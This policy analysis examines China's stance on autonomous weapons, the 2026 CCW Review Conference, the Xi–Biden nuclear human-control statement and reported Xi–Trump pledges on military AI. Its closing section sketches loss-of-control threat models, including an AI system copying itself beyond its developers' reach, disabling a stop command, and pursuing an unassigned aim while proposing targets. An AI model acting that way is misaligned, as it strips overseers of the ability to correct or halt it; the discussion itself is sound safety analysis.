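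Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text defining LAWS. This complicates China's argument about timing, because China had long wanted a shared definition before negotiations and had now joined a consensus on a text that contained one. China could reply that a description in an expert report is provisional, since the group was not to prejudge the nature of any agreement, or that the scope of the rules was still unsettled. Both replies would be reasonable, but China would then need to justify the delay by something other than the lack of an agreed description.

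China had a chance to address this the following week, when the parties met for three days to prepare for the Review Conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026), an unofficial machine-made transcript, shows that China was the first country to speak in the general exchange of views. Its delegate favoured new rules for emerging technologies and hoped that the parties would use the GGE's report to reach "a commonly acceptable plan of work". The delegate did not mention a protocol, a prohibition or the five characteristics, or say whether conditions were now ripe.

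Other delegations at the same meeting were more specific about what they wanted.

| Delegation | What it wanted from the Review Conference |
|---|---|
| Panama | A sixth CCW protocol with prohibitions and restrictions |
| Sri Lanka | An explicit mandate to negotiate a binding instrument |
| Austria | A mandate to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's report |
| New Zealand | A move from deliberation to negotiating binding rules |
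| France | A new mandate to discuss a future instrument |
| Japan | Further GGE work towards rules that can command consensus |
| China | A plan of work, acceptable to all, based on the GGE's report |
| United States | A new mandate that builds on the GGE's report |
| Russia | Continued discussion of "separate questions" |

China's request is closer to those of Japan and the United States than to Austria's. But a government that wants a treaty can word its opening request cautiously, and "commonly acceptable" naturally describes any outcome in a body that works by consensus.

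Sun Xiaobo of the Foreign Ministry gave the next major Chinese statement in the First Committee on 8 October. According to China Daily, his four principles for military AI were human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. He said people must remain "the ultimate responsible actors" and "relevant weapons systems" must stay under human control. He also warned against using AI to seek "absolute military superiority". Most of this repeats the 2021 position paper. Sun supported a UN role in developing international rules, provided regulation was balanced against technological development and peaceful uses. In the reported remarks, he did not say what the Review Conference, then five weeks away, should decide.

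### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and was due to last five days. The United States had already submitted a paper proposing five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument. According to Edwards, it argued that governments could adopt and update non-binding rules faster, and that nobody had established a need for new prohibitions. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

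Løvold followed the drafting as it moved behind closed doors. The wording of the mandate changed in roughly these steps:

| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate", a "protocol" or "instrument or instruments", with the alternatives still in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
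| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The first version would have committed the parties to working on a treaty. By 2:00 the text left open whether the result would be binding, but it still promised negotiations and some prohibitions. Russia reportedly objected to the negotiations and the prohibitions, and the last version omits them. The expert group will continue until 2028 and will recommend whether its text should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) ("No agreement to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons, drafting to continue until 2028").

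CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker agreement to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. An Arab News article with the same title (2026) singles out Russia. Løvold, who gives the fullest account of the last night, does not mention China. These accounts therefore do not show what China said in the closed talks. China may have backed the word "negotiate", objected to it quietly or stayed out of the argument. The final text passed by consensus, so China did not block it.

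The outcome suits the position China took in September. China got a plan of work within the CCW that everyone could accept, and nobody has to decide about a treaty for now. But the parties also removed things China has advocated for years. It has supported a protocol on LAWS, at least in principle, since 2016, and the 2:00 draft's reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" left room for its 2022 scheme. If China was eager to see its proposal become law, it had a reason to defend those words, but there is no account of it doing so.

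This is suggestive but not conclusive. Journalists had reason to focus on the states that were openly holding up agreement, and Chinese diplomats might have supported the phrase without insisting on it. Xi and Trump also discussed military AI in Shenzhen that month. China may have preferred not to quarrel with Washington over it in Geneva, though there is no direct evidence of this.

### Why China prefers the CCW

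In September 2026 China's delegate called the CCW's role in conventional arms control "irreplaceable". According to Mako, China favours the CCW because all the major military powers are members. The United States and Japan made similar arguments at the preparatory meeting, where the American delegate said the CCW had "all of the key countries" and Japan's ambassador mentioned its "major players".

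There is a good case for this, because a ban on autonomous weapons would achieve little if the states most able to build them stayed outside it. China, Russia and the United States have not joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which its supporters negotiated outside the CCW. Several European countries have recently withdrawn from that treaty because of the threat from Russia, which was free to use a weapon they had given up. Al-Monitor gives these withdrawals as part of the background to the 2026 talks. But the treaty still binds most countries, and it exists because its supporters stopped waiting for the major powers.

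The less flattering explanation is that consensus protects China from rules it dislikes. Mako argues that China's narrow criteria for a ban help keep the parties divided, and that its insistence on waiting until conditions are ripe leaves room for the PLA's plans. The veto protects China from political and commercial pressure rather than legal obligations, since no treaty could bind it without its consent, wherever other states wrote it. If a large majority adopted a ban elsewhere, other governments could judge Chinese weapons by that standard, and some might refuse to buy them.

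The General Assembly offers a partial test of the two explanations, because all the major powers belong to it but none can block a resolution there. If their presence were enough, the Assembly would serve as well as the CCW. China could reasonably answer that the major powers must also agree to the rules, because an outvoted power will ignore them. But that is an argument for consensus itself, which in practice lets each major power block the rules.

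China is willing to use the General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, when it drafts the resolution itself. In his October statement, Sun announced that China would again submit a draft resolution there on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of science and technology, China Daily reported. On LAWS, Austria and its partners write the resolutions and China abstains.

The protective explanation accounts for more of China's recent conduct than the explanation that China wants to keep the major powers together. The second does not explain why China abstained in 2025 on a resolution that left the work in the CCW, or why it was silent in September 2026 about whether its conditions for negotiating had been met. But there is no reported case of China alone blocking a text on LAWS, and it has not needed to because Russia and the United States have objected so openly. If those two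 governments accepted binding rules before 2028, China would have to agree to a ban wider than its own or oppose it in public.

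## The 2024 Xi–Biden statement on nuclear weapons

Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office, and agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is China's best-known commitment on AI and nuclear weapons, and China made it outside the CCW, which covers only conventional weapons. The commitment is one sentence long, and what it covers depends on what counts as "the decision".

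### Two accounts of one meeting

The presidents did not sign a document, and each government published its own account of their meeting. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

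The main Chinese account, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has almost the same sentence on nuclear weapons but does not mention developing military AI prudently. About three and a half hours later, the ministry published its spokesperson's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which lists both points among the "common understandings" of the meeting.

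| Point | White House readout | Main Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | "affirmed the need" | "stressed the need" | "affirmed the need" |
| Prudent and responsible development of military AI | Included | Absent | Included |
| Dealing with the risks of AI systems and making AI safer | Included | Absent | Included |
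| International cooperation and "AI for good" | Included | Included | Included |

China therefore accepted the sentence on military AI but gave it less prominence. It may have wanted to avoid drawing attention to a line that concerns the PLA's everyday programmes. But the main readout also omits the uncontroversial line on AI safety, so an editor may have cut both lines to save space.

In all three texts, the sentence about nuclear weapons does not mention AI, and the link comes from the surrounding sentences, which are all about AI. News agencies made the link explicit. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) refers to human control "instead of AI", and Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) makes the contrast in its headline. Read literally, the sentence would also rule out a simple automatic trigger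 without AI.

In the Chinese readout, which Han and Yang reported for Xinhua, the two sides agree that they 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定. The natural translation matches the official English, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The grammar also permits "should uphold the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons", which would cover their use as a whole. The narrower reading is safer because both of the ministry's English versions follow it.

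The matching sentences come close to a joint statement, though not a legally binding one. They do not define "control" or "decision", or provide for any inspection or follow-up meeting. "Maintaining" control means continuing an existing arrangement, so neither president had to admit that anything needed to change.

### How China came to accept it

The United States, Britain and France had already gone further in 2022, when they jointly told the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The American nuclear policy review that October contained a similar promise. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly asked China and Russia to make matching statements.

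China was slow to respond. Before Xi and Biden met in California in November 2023, press reports had predicted a pledge on AI and nuclear weapons, but the presidents agreed only to government talks on AI. The talks, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024, produced no joint text, and the short public accounts did not mention nuclear weapons. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions.

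Talks on nuclear arms were also going badly. Sun Xiaobo of the Foreign Ministry had met American officials in November 2023, but in July 2024 China suspended the consultations in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks for months before the Lima meeting. In September China also turned down the Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action, which had a broader nuclear provision.

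In October, GZERO Media notes, the Biden administration included a prohibition in a national security memo. The framework issued with the memo barred US agencies from using AI to remove people from actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. Biden could then ask Xi for a narrower commitment than the one that already applied to the US government.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in Lima that this was the first time the two countries had made such a statement, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) called it a first for China. China's agreement was the new part, since Washington had already held the position for at least two years.

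The narrower wording probably made it easier for China to agree. The Western formula covers everything that informs or executes a decision, including satellites, radars, communications and launch crews, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision itself. The Lima sentence also did not address warhead numbers, the subject China least wants to discuss with the United States.

### From sensor to launch

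A nuclear launch in response to an attack involves at least seven steps. The table shows which steps the Lima sentence covers when read literally, and which are covered by the formula that Britain, France and the United States had adopted.

| Step | What happens | What AI could do | Lima sentence | "Informing and executing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites and radars pick up heat or moving objects | Filter out noise | Not covered | Covered if critical |
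| Warning | A crew or system reports a possible attack | Classify an object as a missile | Not covered | Covered |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real and how large it is | Combine sensor data and estimate confidence | Not covered | Covered |
| Advice | Advisers give the leader options | Rank the options or recommend one | Arguable | Covered |
| Order | The leader decides | Decide in the leader's place | Covered | Covered |
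| Transmission | Staff encode and send the order | Route messages and check codes | Only if a machine could send an order that nobody gave | Covered |
| Launch | Crews fire the missiles | Fire them automatically or change their targets | Only if a machine could fire without an order | Covered |

Advice is the step that is hardest to classify as inside or outside the statement's scope. If software gives a leader three options and leaves out a fourth, such as waiting ten minutes, the leader still decides, but the software has already settled part of the decision by limiting the options. Chinese or American officials could disagree in good faith about whether the statement applies to such software.

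The sentence also does not specify when humans must exercise control. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure that a retaliatory order would get through even if an attack had killed the leadership. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had to act. The Lima sentence does not clearly forbid a version without the officers, which a leader could switch on during a crisis, an hour before dying. In a sense, a person would have decided to retaliate, but nobody could reconsider at the time of launch.

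The best-known case of a person preventing a nuclear disaster involved assessing an attack warning, a step the sentence does not cover. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false and told his superiors so. He was right; the satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket launches. Petrov had no authority over launches, so if software had replaced him, the Soviet leader would still have had full control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but with worse information.

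### A launch order based on an AI warning

In a hypothetical case, an AI system combines satellite and radar data and reports at 3:00 in the morning that sixty missiles are heading for a country's silos. Duty officers can see the result but not how the system reached it, and they pass it on at 3:04. The country's leader is on the line by 3:07. Advisers say the silos will be destroyed by about 3:28, and the leader orders a launch at 3:12.

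Human control was kept under the literal Lima wording, because a leader with the authority to decide heard the warning, could have refused, and gave the order. The wording does not require a minimum time for the decision or a check of the warning.

Five minutes would be enough if the leader knew how far to trust the system, but that is hard to know even when the system is very accurate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it detects 99 of every 100 real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, then a million days would include, on average, one real attack and 100 false alarms, so only about 1% of alarms would be genuine.

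If the two countries were in a severe crisis and the chance of an attack were one in a thousand each day, a million such days would bring 990 alarms about real attacks and still only about a hundred false ones, so an alarm would be genuine about 91% of the time. The same alarm should therefore lead to very different conclusions depending on how likely an attack was beforehand, which is a political judgment that sensors can't supply. Even in such a crisis, a leader who launched at once would have roughly one chance in eleven of starting a nuclear war over a software error.

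The Western formula is more demanding here because the warning "informs" the decision, so people would have to be involved in the warning and assessment. The duty officers were involved, at least formally. It is doubtful that they exercised any control, since they had only four minutes and no means of questioning the result. If they could have compared the result with a radar feed that did not pass through the AI, the case that people were in control would be much stronger.

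AI could also give a leader more time to decide. A system that recognised a real launch a minute sooner, or rejected a false alarm before it reached the duty officer, would make the decision easier. Much depends on whether the government uses the extra minute to check the warning or to launch faster.

### No first use and faster warning

Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Xie reports in *China underlines 'no first use' nuclear weapons policy* that Li Song repeated the promise at the UN in 2022, while a Communist Party congress in Beijing was hearing about the need for a "strong system of strategic deterrence". Global Times (2025) reported that the Foreign Ministry repeated it in October 2025.

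In its strictest form, the policy means that China retaliates only after nuclear weapons have exploded on its territory. A false warning from a computer would not trigger a launch, because the leadership would be waiting for unmistakable proof of an attack. A country with that policy gives up almost nothing by agreeing to the Lima sentence, and it matters much less that the sentence does not mention sensing and warning.

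China's command arrangements also fit the pledge. Only the top leadership, acting through the Central Military Commission, can order nuclear use, and for decades China stored most of its warheads separately from its missiles in peacetime. The Party does not trust generals with this decision, so it is unlikely to delegate it to software. But keeping the decision at the top makes the leader more dependent on the information his subordinates send him.

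The statement fits China's nuclear policy less closely if China intends to launch before the first incoming warhead explodes. The Pentagon has reported since 2020 that China is moving towards launch on warning, which Chinese military writers call "early warning counterstrike" (预警反击). It says Chinese satellites can detect a missile about 90 seconds after launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a leader might have about twenty minutes to decide, and much less if a submarine fired from nearby.

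A 2013 textbook from the PLA's Academy of Military Science argued that China could fire once it had confirmed that enemy missiles were in flight, and that doing so would be consistent with no first use. But if the warning were wrong, China would unintentionally have used nuclear weapons first, and the leader who gave the order would have believed that he was keeping the promises of both no first use and human control. Launch on warning therefore makes the steps that the Lima sentence leaves out more important. These reports do not establish that China uses AI for nuclear warning, but launch on warning leaves so little time that China has a reason to use it.

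The growth of China's arsenal adds to American suspicion. In November 2025 the American delegation told the General Assembly's First Committee that China was carrying out the largest nuclear build-up since the Cold War, "with no end in sight", according to a machine-generated transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). In October, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs had rejected such accusations as misrepresentations.

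### The UN resolution on AI in nuclear command

In autumn 2025 Mexico put forward the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that carry warnings to leaders and orders to the forces. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), takes note of the Lima statement and urges other countries to make "similar explicit declarations". It also cites the longer British and French formula.

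The resolution's demands go well beyond the Lima statement. States must keep "human control and oversight" over the whole command system, including any AI in it. The resolution urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that explain how they do this and confirm that their systems will not start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. The dangers it lists include shorter response times, hacking, and false or misleading output from AI. For the 3:00 warning, a government would have to show that people controlled and oversaw both the system that produced the warning and the final order.

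The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. China abstained, according to the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). China also abstained in separate votes on two paragraphs, one about AI's technical weaknesses and one that put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents, which include the United States, Russia, Britain and France but not China. China almost certainly abstained again. In the committee, six of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Israel and North Korea, voted against the draft, although three of those six had made the commitments it praised. The other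 three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

China explained its vote, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), but the UN's summary of the Assembly's vote does not give its reasons. Those of other governments offer some guidance:

- India said that humans would take any decision to use its nuclear weapons, but that the subject needed more study, that states did not share an understanding of the concepts, and that AI might improve command systems.
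- Japan, which also abstained, wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.
- Russia voted against. It objected to separating nuclear AI from the wider strategic balance, thought that nuclear-armed states should be the main ones to discuss it, and complained that nobody had agreed on what "human control" means, according to a United Nations transcript.

China could share India's view without contradicting anything it agreed to in Lima. The request to publish policies is another likely obstacle. In the same debate, China's delegate opposed a Japanese resolution on disarmament and said that transparency about nuclear forces should be voluntary and depend on each country's circumstances. Mexico's text makes reporting voluntary and allows for national security, but it still creates an expectation to report, which China might not want to face every year. Such reluctance would also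 explain why China did not support keeping the subject on the agenda.

Supporters also had complaints. Egypt regretted how much Mexico had weakened the text to win over nuclear-armed states that "still elected to turn their back". Switzerland thought the text did not sufficiently address what human control requires for nuclear weapons in particular. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* describes the result as a cautious step, limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

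### Whether the pledge still stands

Neither government has withdrawn the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, but both did little in 2025 to reaffirm it. In October, Ambassador Shen Jian presented China's principles for military AI to the First Committee (Shen, 2025, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*). The first principle, to be "prudent and responsible" (慎重负责), is close to the Lima sentence on military AI, but the passage on these principles does not mention nuclear weapons.

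The United States, under President Trump, voted against a resolution that quoted the US pledge. Britain and France also voted against it, so the vote was not necessarily a rejection of the pledge. In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) connects the vote to a wider American objection to global governance of AI. At their 2026 summits, Xi and Trump took up human control again in broader terms.

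### What the statement was worth

Sceptics can point out that Xi and Biden promised only to continue what both countries were already doing. Neither country had said it wanted to let a machine order a nuclear strike, and leaders have strong reasons of their own to keep that power. Outsiders cannot verify the promise, and it does not cover warning systems, where AI is most likely to be useful and its mistakes would be most dangerous. These points are hard to dispute as a description of the forces that existed in 2024.

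It is less convincing about the future. Perimeter shows that a government which fears losing its leaders in a first strike may look for ways to retaliate without them. Faster missiles and larger arsenals make that more tempting. A public promise gives officials who oppose such a system something to cite, and gives the other side grounds to complain if evidence of one appears.

The statement also set a precedent, though a weaker one than its supporters hoped. China had avoided nuclear talks with Washington for months before accepting a sentence about nuclear weapons at the highest level. A year later, the General Assembly was quoting that sentence to other governments. But when Mexico tried to extend it from the decision to use nuclear weapons to the systems behind that decision, China abstained and the United States voted no.

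The most useful next step would be for American and Chinese officials to discuss what the word "decision" covers. They could discuss whether it includes the advice software gives a leader, or whether each side requires a second source of warning that does not depend on AI. They could do this without revealing how many missiles they have or where they are. The Lima agreement gave them a reason to raise these questions, though neither side committed to answering them.

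## What Xi and Trump said about military AI in 2026

Xi and Trump met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and AI came up each time. After the Shenzhen meeting, a member of Trump's cabinet announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. China's readout of the meeting does not mention this agreement, so the claim comes only from the American side.

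### Beijing and Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On the flight home he told reporters that he and Xi had discussed AI guardrails and "talked about possibly working together" on them, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. When a reporter asked which guardrails, he answered "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". The two presidents signed nothing on the subject, but Chow (2026) notes in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that they agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety.

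Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), published three days before the Washington summit, describes those talks as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. Chinese state radio called them the first dialogue on AI under that arrangement.

At the White House on 24 September, Xi said publicly that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to ensure that the development of AI "is always under human control". Trump had earlier written on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took the post to mean that he still opposed guardrails.

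In Xinhua's Chinese readout of the private talks, Xi calls for 保持人类对人工智能技术的管控, "maintaining human management and control of AI technology". He also wants the two countries to prevent the misuse or malicious use of AI. Trump, in the same readout, says that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it. The readout does not mention military AI. Xi's call for human control covers AI technology as a whole, which is broader and vaguer than the "relevant weapon systems" in China's position papers.

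### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

The September visit produced one AI agreement that both governments put in writing. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two nearly identical versions. The countries would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November in China's version and by November in the US version.

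The two versions differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's version uses "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. China kept using the old one in both Chinese and English. The word itself matters little, but two months before Shenzhen the White House had announced an agreement with Xi that does not appear in China's own texts.

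The published sentences do not define an incident, name the officials who would answer calls or require either side to report anything. Da Wei, who heads Tsinghua CISS, described the channel to CCTV, the state broadcaster, as a 通报机制, a mechanism for notifying the other side. The official term, 沟通渠道, means only a channel for communication. The difference would matter after an accident, because only a duty to notify would oblige a government to contact the other side.

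The channel was still unfinished a week before Shenzhen. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), it would cover serious incidents involving each country's superintelligence models, and the governments also planned to compare methods for testing advanced models. The channel seems meant for reporting that a powerful general-purpose model has done something dangerous, such as attacking computer networks, and less clearly for incidents such as a drone firing on the wrong ship.

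China's list of results also separates AI from military crisis communication. The AI dialogue and the incident channel are the seventh of eight points in Xinhua's list. A separate closing sentence, which does not mention AI, says the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention soon.

### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Xi and Trump met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Three accounts of what they said about AI appeared within about a day.

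| | Chinese readout, 19 November | Trump, 19 November | Bessent, 20 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Official summary | Remarks to the press | Television interview |
| On AI | Both countries should guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control" | "Minimum guardrails", and a discussion of superintelligence | Humans involved in military decisions, no autonomy for "major military actions" |
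| Armed forces | Not mentioned | Not mentioned in the reported remarks | The main point |
| Whose position | Xi's | Both presidents' | Both presidents' |

The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), presents the sentence on AI as Xi's statement of what the countries should do. The one agreement it reports, with the words "the two sides agreed", was to draw up an action plan for the relationship in general. According to the Chinese account in September, Trump supported cooperation on AI. The November account reports his remarks on bilateral relations and Taiwan, but none on AI.

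Trump's account describes more of an agreement but has even less content. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he and Xi shared a strong interest in superintelligence but did not go into what it meant. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) quotes the phrase as "joint guardrails" and adds that Trump gave no details. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation.

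The account of the military pledge comes from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who spoke to CNBC on his return from Shenzhen. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying the presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by SI. He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He called the agreement very important and said competition over AI would not affect it.

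### Whether Xi agreed to it

No published text supports Bessent's account. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, did not find the agreement in any of the written statements released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote nine days after the meeting that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

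The Chinese Defence Ministry had a chance to confirm it on 26 November, when a reporter mentioned the Shenzhen meeting and asked whether China would welcome a visit by the American defence secretary. The spokesman, Senior Colonel Chen Xi, replied that the two militaries would carry out the leaders' "important consensus" (重要共识), according to China Military Online's *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026) ("Transcript of the Defence Ministry's regular press conference, November 2026"). Nobody had asked him about AI, and he did not mention it in that answer.

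China's silence is not a denial, since its main readout of the 2024 Lima meeting also left out a sentence on military AI that China had accepted. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* found that after the May summit, the White House highlighted Chinese commitments on rare earths, while China's readouts omitted the subject. The Asia Group suggests that Beijing may have wanted to keep its flexibility. If China treated the military pledge the same way, Xi could have agreed to it but preferred not to publish it.

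Bessent may also have reported a general remark as a specific one. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, and an American official who wanted to show results from the trip could have taken that as a promise about weapons. The September claim about "super intelligence" is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

It is quite plausible that the presidents discussed military AI and that Xi endorsed a role for people, since Chinese officials had often done so. It is much less certain that he accepted a limit on "major" actions. China's statements on military AI refer to "relevant" weapon systems, or to all of them, and do not distinguish major operations from minor ones. The word "major" is therefore more likely to have come from the American side, though this is an inference from vocabulary.

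The pledge had no visible effect on the CCW's review conference in Geneva, which settled on its weakened mandate hours after Bessent's interview.

### What "major" and "involved" leave open

Bessent's three phrases describe different rules. The first covers any military decision, the second only major actions, and the third only the launch of a major operation. He was speaking off the cuff, so it would be a mistake to read them as treaty language. But they are the only wording there is, and each would allow an army to do different things.

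| Case | "Any military decisions" | "Major military actions" | Launch of a "major military operation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun shoots down a missile while the crew watches | Met if watching counts as involvement | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Officers approve 1,000 targets proposed by software, at twenty seconds each | Met | Met | Met |
| A general orders an invasion, and drones choose their own targets for a week | Met only if the first order counts for every later attack | Arguable | Met |
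| A patrolling drone sinks a warship in peacetime without asking anyone | Breached, unless sending out the patrol counts | Depends on whether one sinking is major | Probably not covered |

"Major" could refer to the number of troops or weapons, the number of deaths, or the political consequences, and these often differ. The lone drone in the last row uses very little force but might start a war, so a rule against accidental escalation would need to cover it first. An army could also describe a thousand drones each attacking one truck as one major operation or as a thousand minor actions, and only the first description would require a person.

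"Involved" is a weaker requirement than "control". An analyst who loads a map into the targeting software is involved in the attack but may be unable to direct, supervise or stop it. The United States, Britain and France used both words in their 2022 nuclear commitment, which suggests that they saw a difference in meaning. But "involved" has a diplomatic advantage because it avoids the term "human control", which American diplomats reject, and China could accept the weaker word without contradicting its own position.

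Both armed forces could probably keep such a promise without changing anything, because a commander already orders every large operation and that order would satisfy the third phrasing. The first phrasing would cover individual attacks by weapons that select their own targets, but it would constrain the two militaries only if "involvement" meant more than switching the weapon on.

### A wider pledge on weaker evidence

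The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which no government has made since 1945. The reported Shenzhen pledge would cover that decision too, since any nuclear strike is a major military action, but it would also apply to conventional force, including missile strikes, blockades and air campaigns. Armed forces already use AI in these operations and have much more reason to let it act quickly in them than in a nuclear strike. A pledge about conventional war is harder to keep and would apply far more often.

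The evidence for the Shenzhen pledge is weaker than for the Lima statement. In Lima both governments published the same sentence, which the UN General Assembly later quoted. For Shenzhen the only source is an American official who spoke a day later and whose department runs economic policy, not military policy. If the PLA opened a large attack with a fully autonomous swarm, American diplomats would have no Chinese statement of the pledge to cite. Chinese diplomats would have the same problem if the United States did so, because the Trump administration has not put the pledge in writing either.

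China could easily fix this by repeating the sentence at a press briefing or including it in the action plan the two sides agreed to draw up. If the published plan omits the sentence, Bessent's version will look more doubtful.

### The two militaries' talks in November

American and Chinese officers met twice in November. On 2 and 3 November, they held the fourth meeting of a working group on crisis communication and prevention in Washington. They discussed how to carry out the leaders' consensus, communicate better, and avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, according to the Chinese Ministry of National Defense's *2026年11月中旬国防部例行新闻发布* (2026) ("Defence Ministry's regular news release, mid-November 2026"). From 18 to 20 November, while Xi and Trump were in Shenzhen, officers held their annual talks on maritime safety in Shanghai. They reviewed how well both sides had followed their code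 of conduct for encounters between ships and aircraft, according to China Military Online.

The Chinese descriptions of these meetings do not mention AI, but they are only a sentence or two long, so the officers may still have discussed it. Miscalculation could also include a software error. Still, the meetings are not evidence that the militaries have begun to carry out the Shenzhen pledge, because the Washington meeting took place more than two weeks before Bessent announced the pledge, and the maritime talks are held every year.

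They do show that the two militaries have working contacts, which they would need in an incident involving an autonomous weapon. If an uncrewed Chinese boat rammed an American destroyer, the American captain would want to know at once whether someone had ordered the attack or a software error had caused it. Officers could ask through the military channel, but they have no published rule on what to disclose about software. The AI incident channel might bring in people who understand the software, but it reportedly covers advanced models, not boats. The planned memorandum on crisis communication could specify which channel to use. China's account of the November meeting in Washington does not mention anyone having signed it.

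## How military control relates to loss of control over AI

The incident channel that China and the United States planned in 2026 seems meant for accidents with advanced AI models, while their military officers talk separately about miscalculation at sea and in the air. China's documents make a similar division, although its diplomats often call for control over AI and control over weapons in the same sentence. Civilian experts write the Chinese guidance on runaway AI for companies and users, not armed forces, and China's papers on weapons cover only some of the dangers in that guidance.

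### Three ways to lose control

An operator can lose control of a weapon. For example, if jamming blocks a drone's recall command, the drone keeps attacking. A better radio link would reduce this danger.

People can also approve what a machine recommends without really judging it. An officer who accepts a list of targets after a glance may have a working off switch but see no reason to press it. To judge the list, the officer needs time, information from another source and permission to refuse, rather than better equipment.

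AI safety researchers worry most about a general AI system acting against its developers, for example by copying itself to computers they do not control. This could happen in a company's data centre with no weapon involved. A stop command is less reliable here than in the other two cases because the system might disable it.

These failures can combine. Suppose an army uses a general-purpose AI model to propose targets, and the model starts to pursue an aim that nobody gave it. Officers who approve targets at a glance would probably approve the model's bad proposals too.

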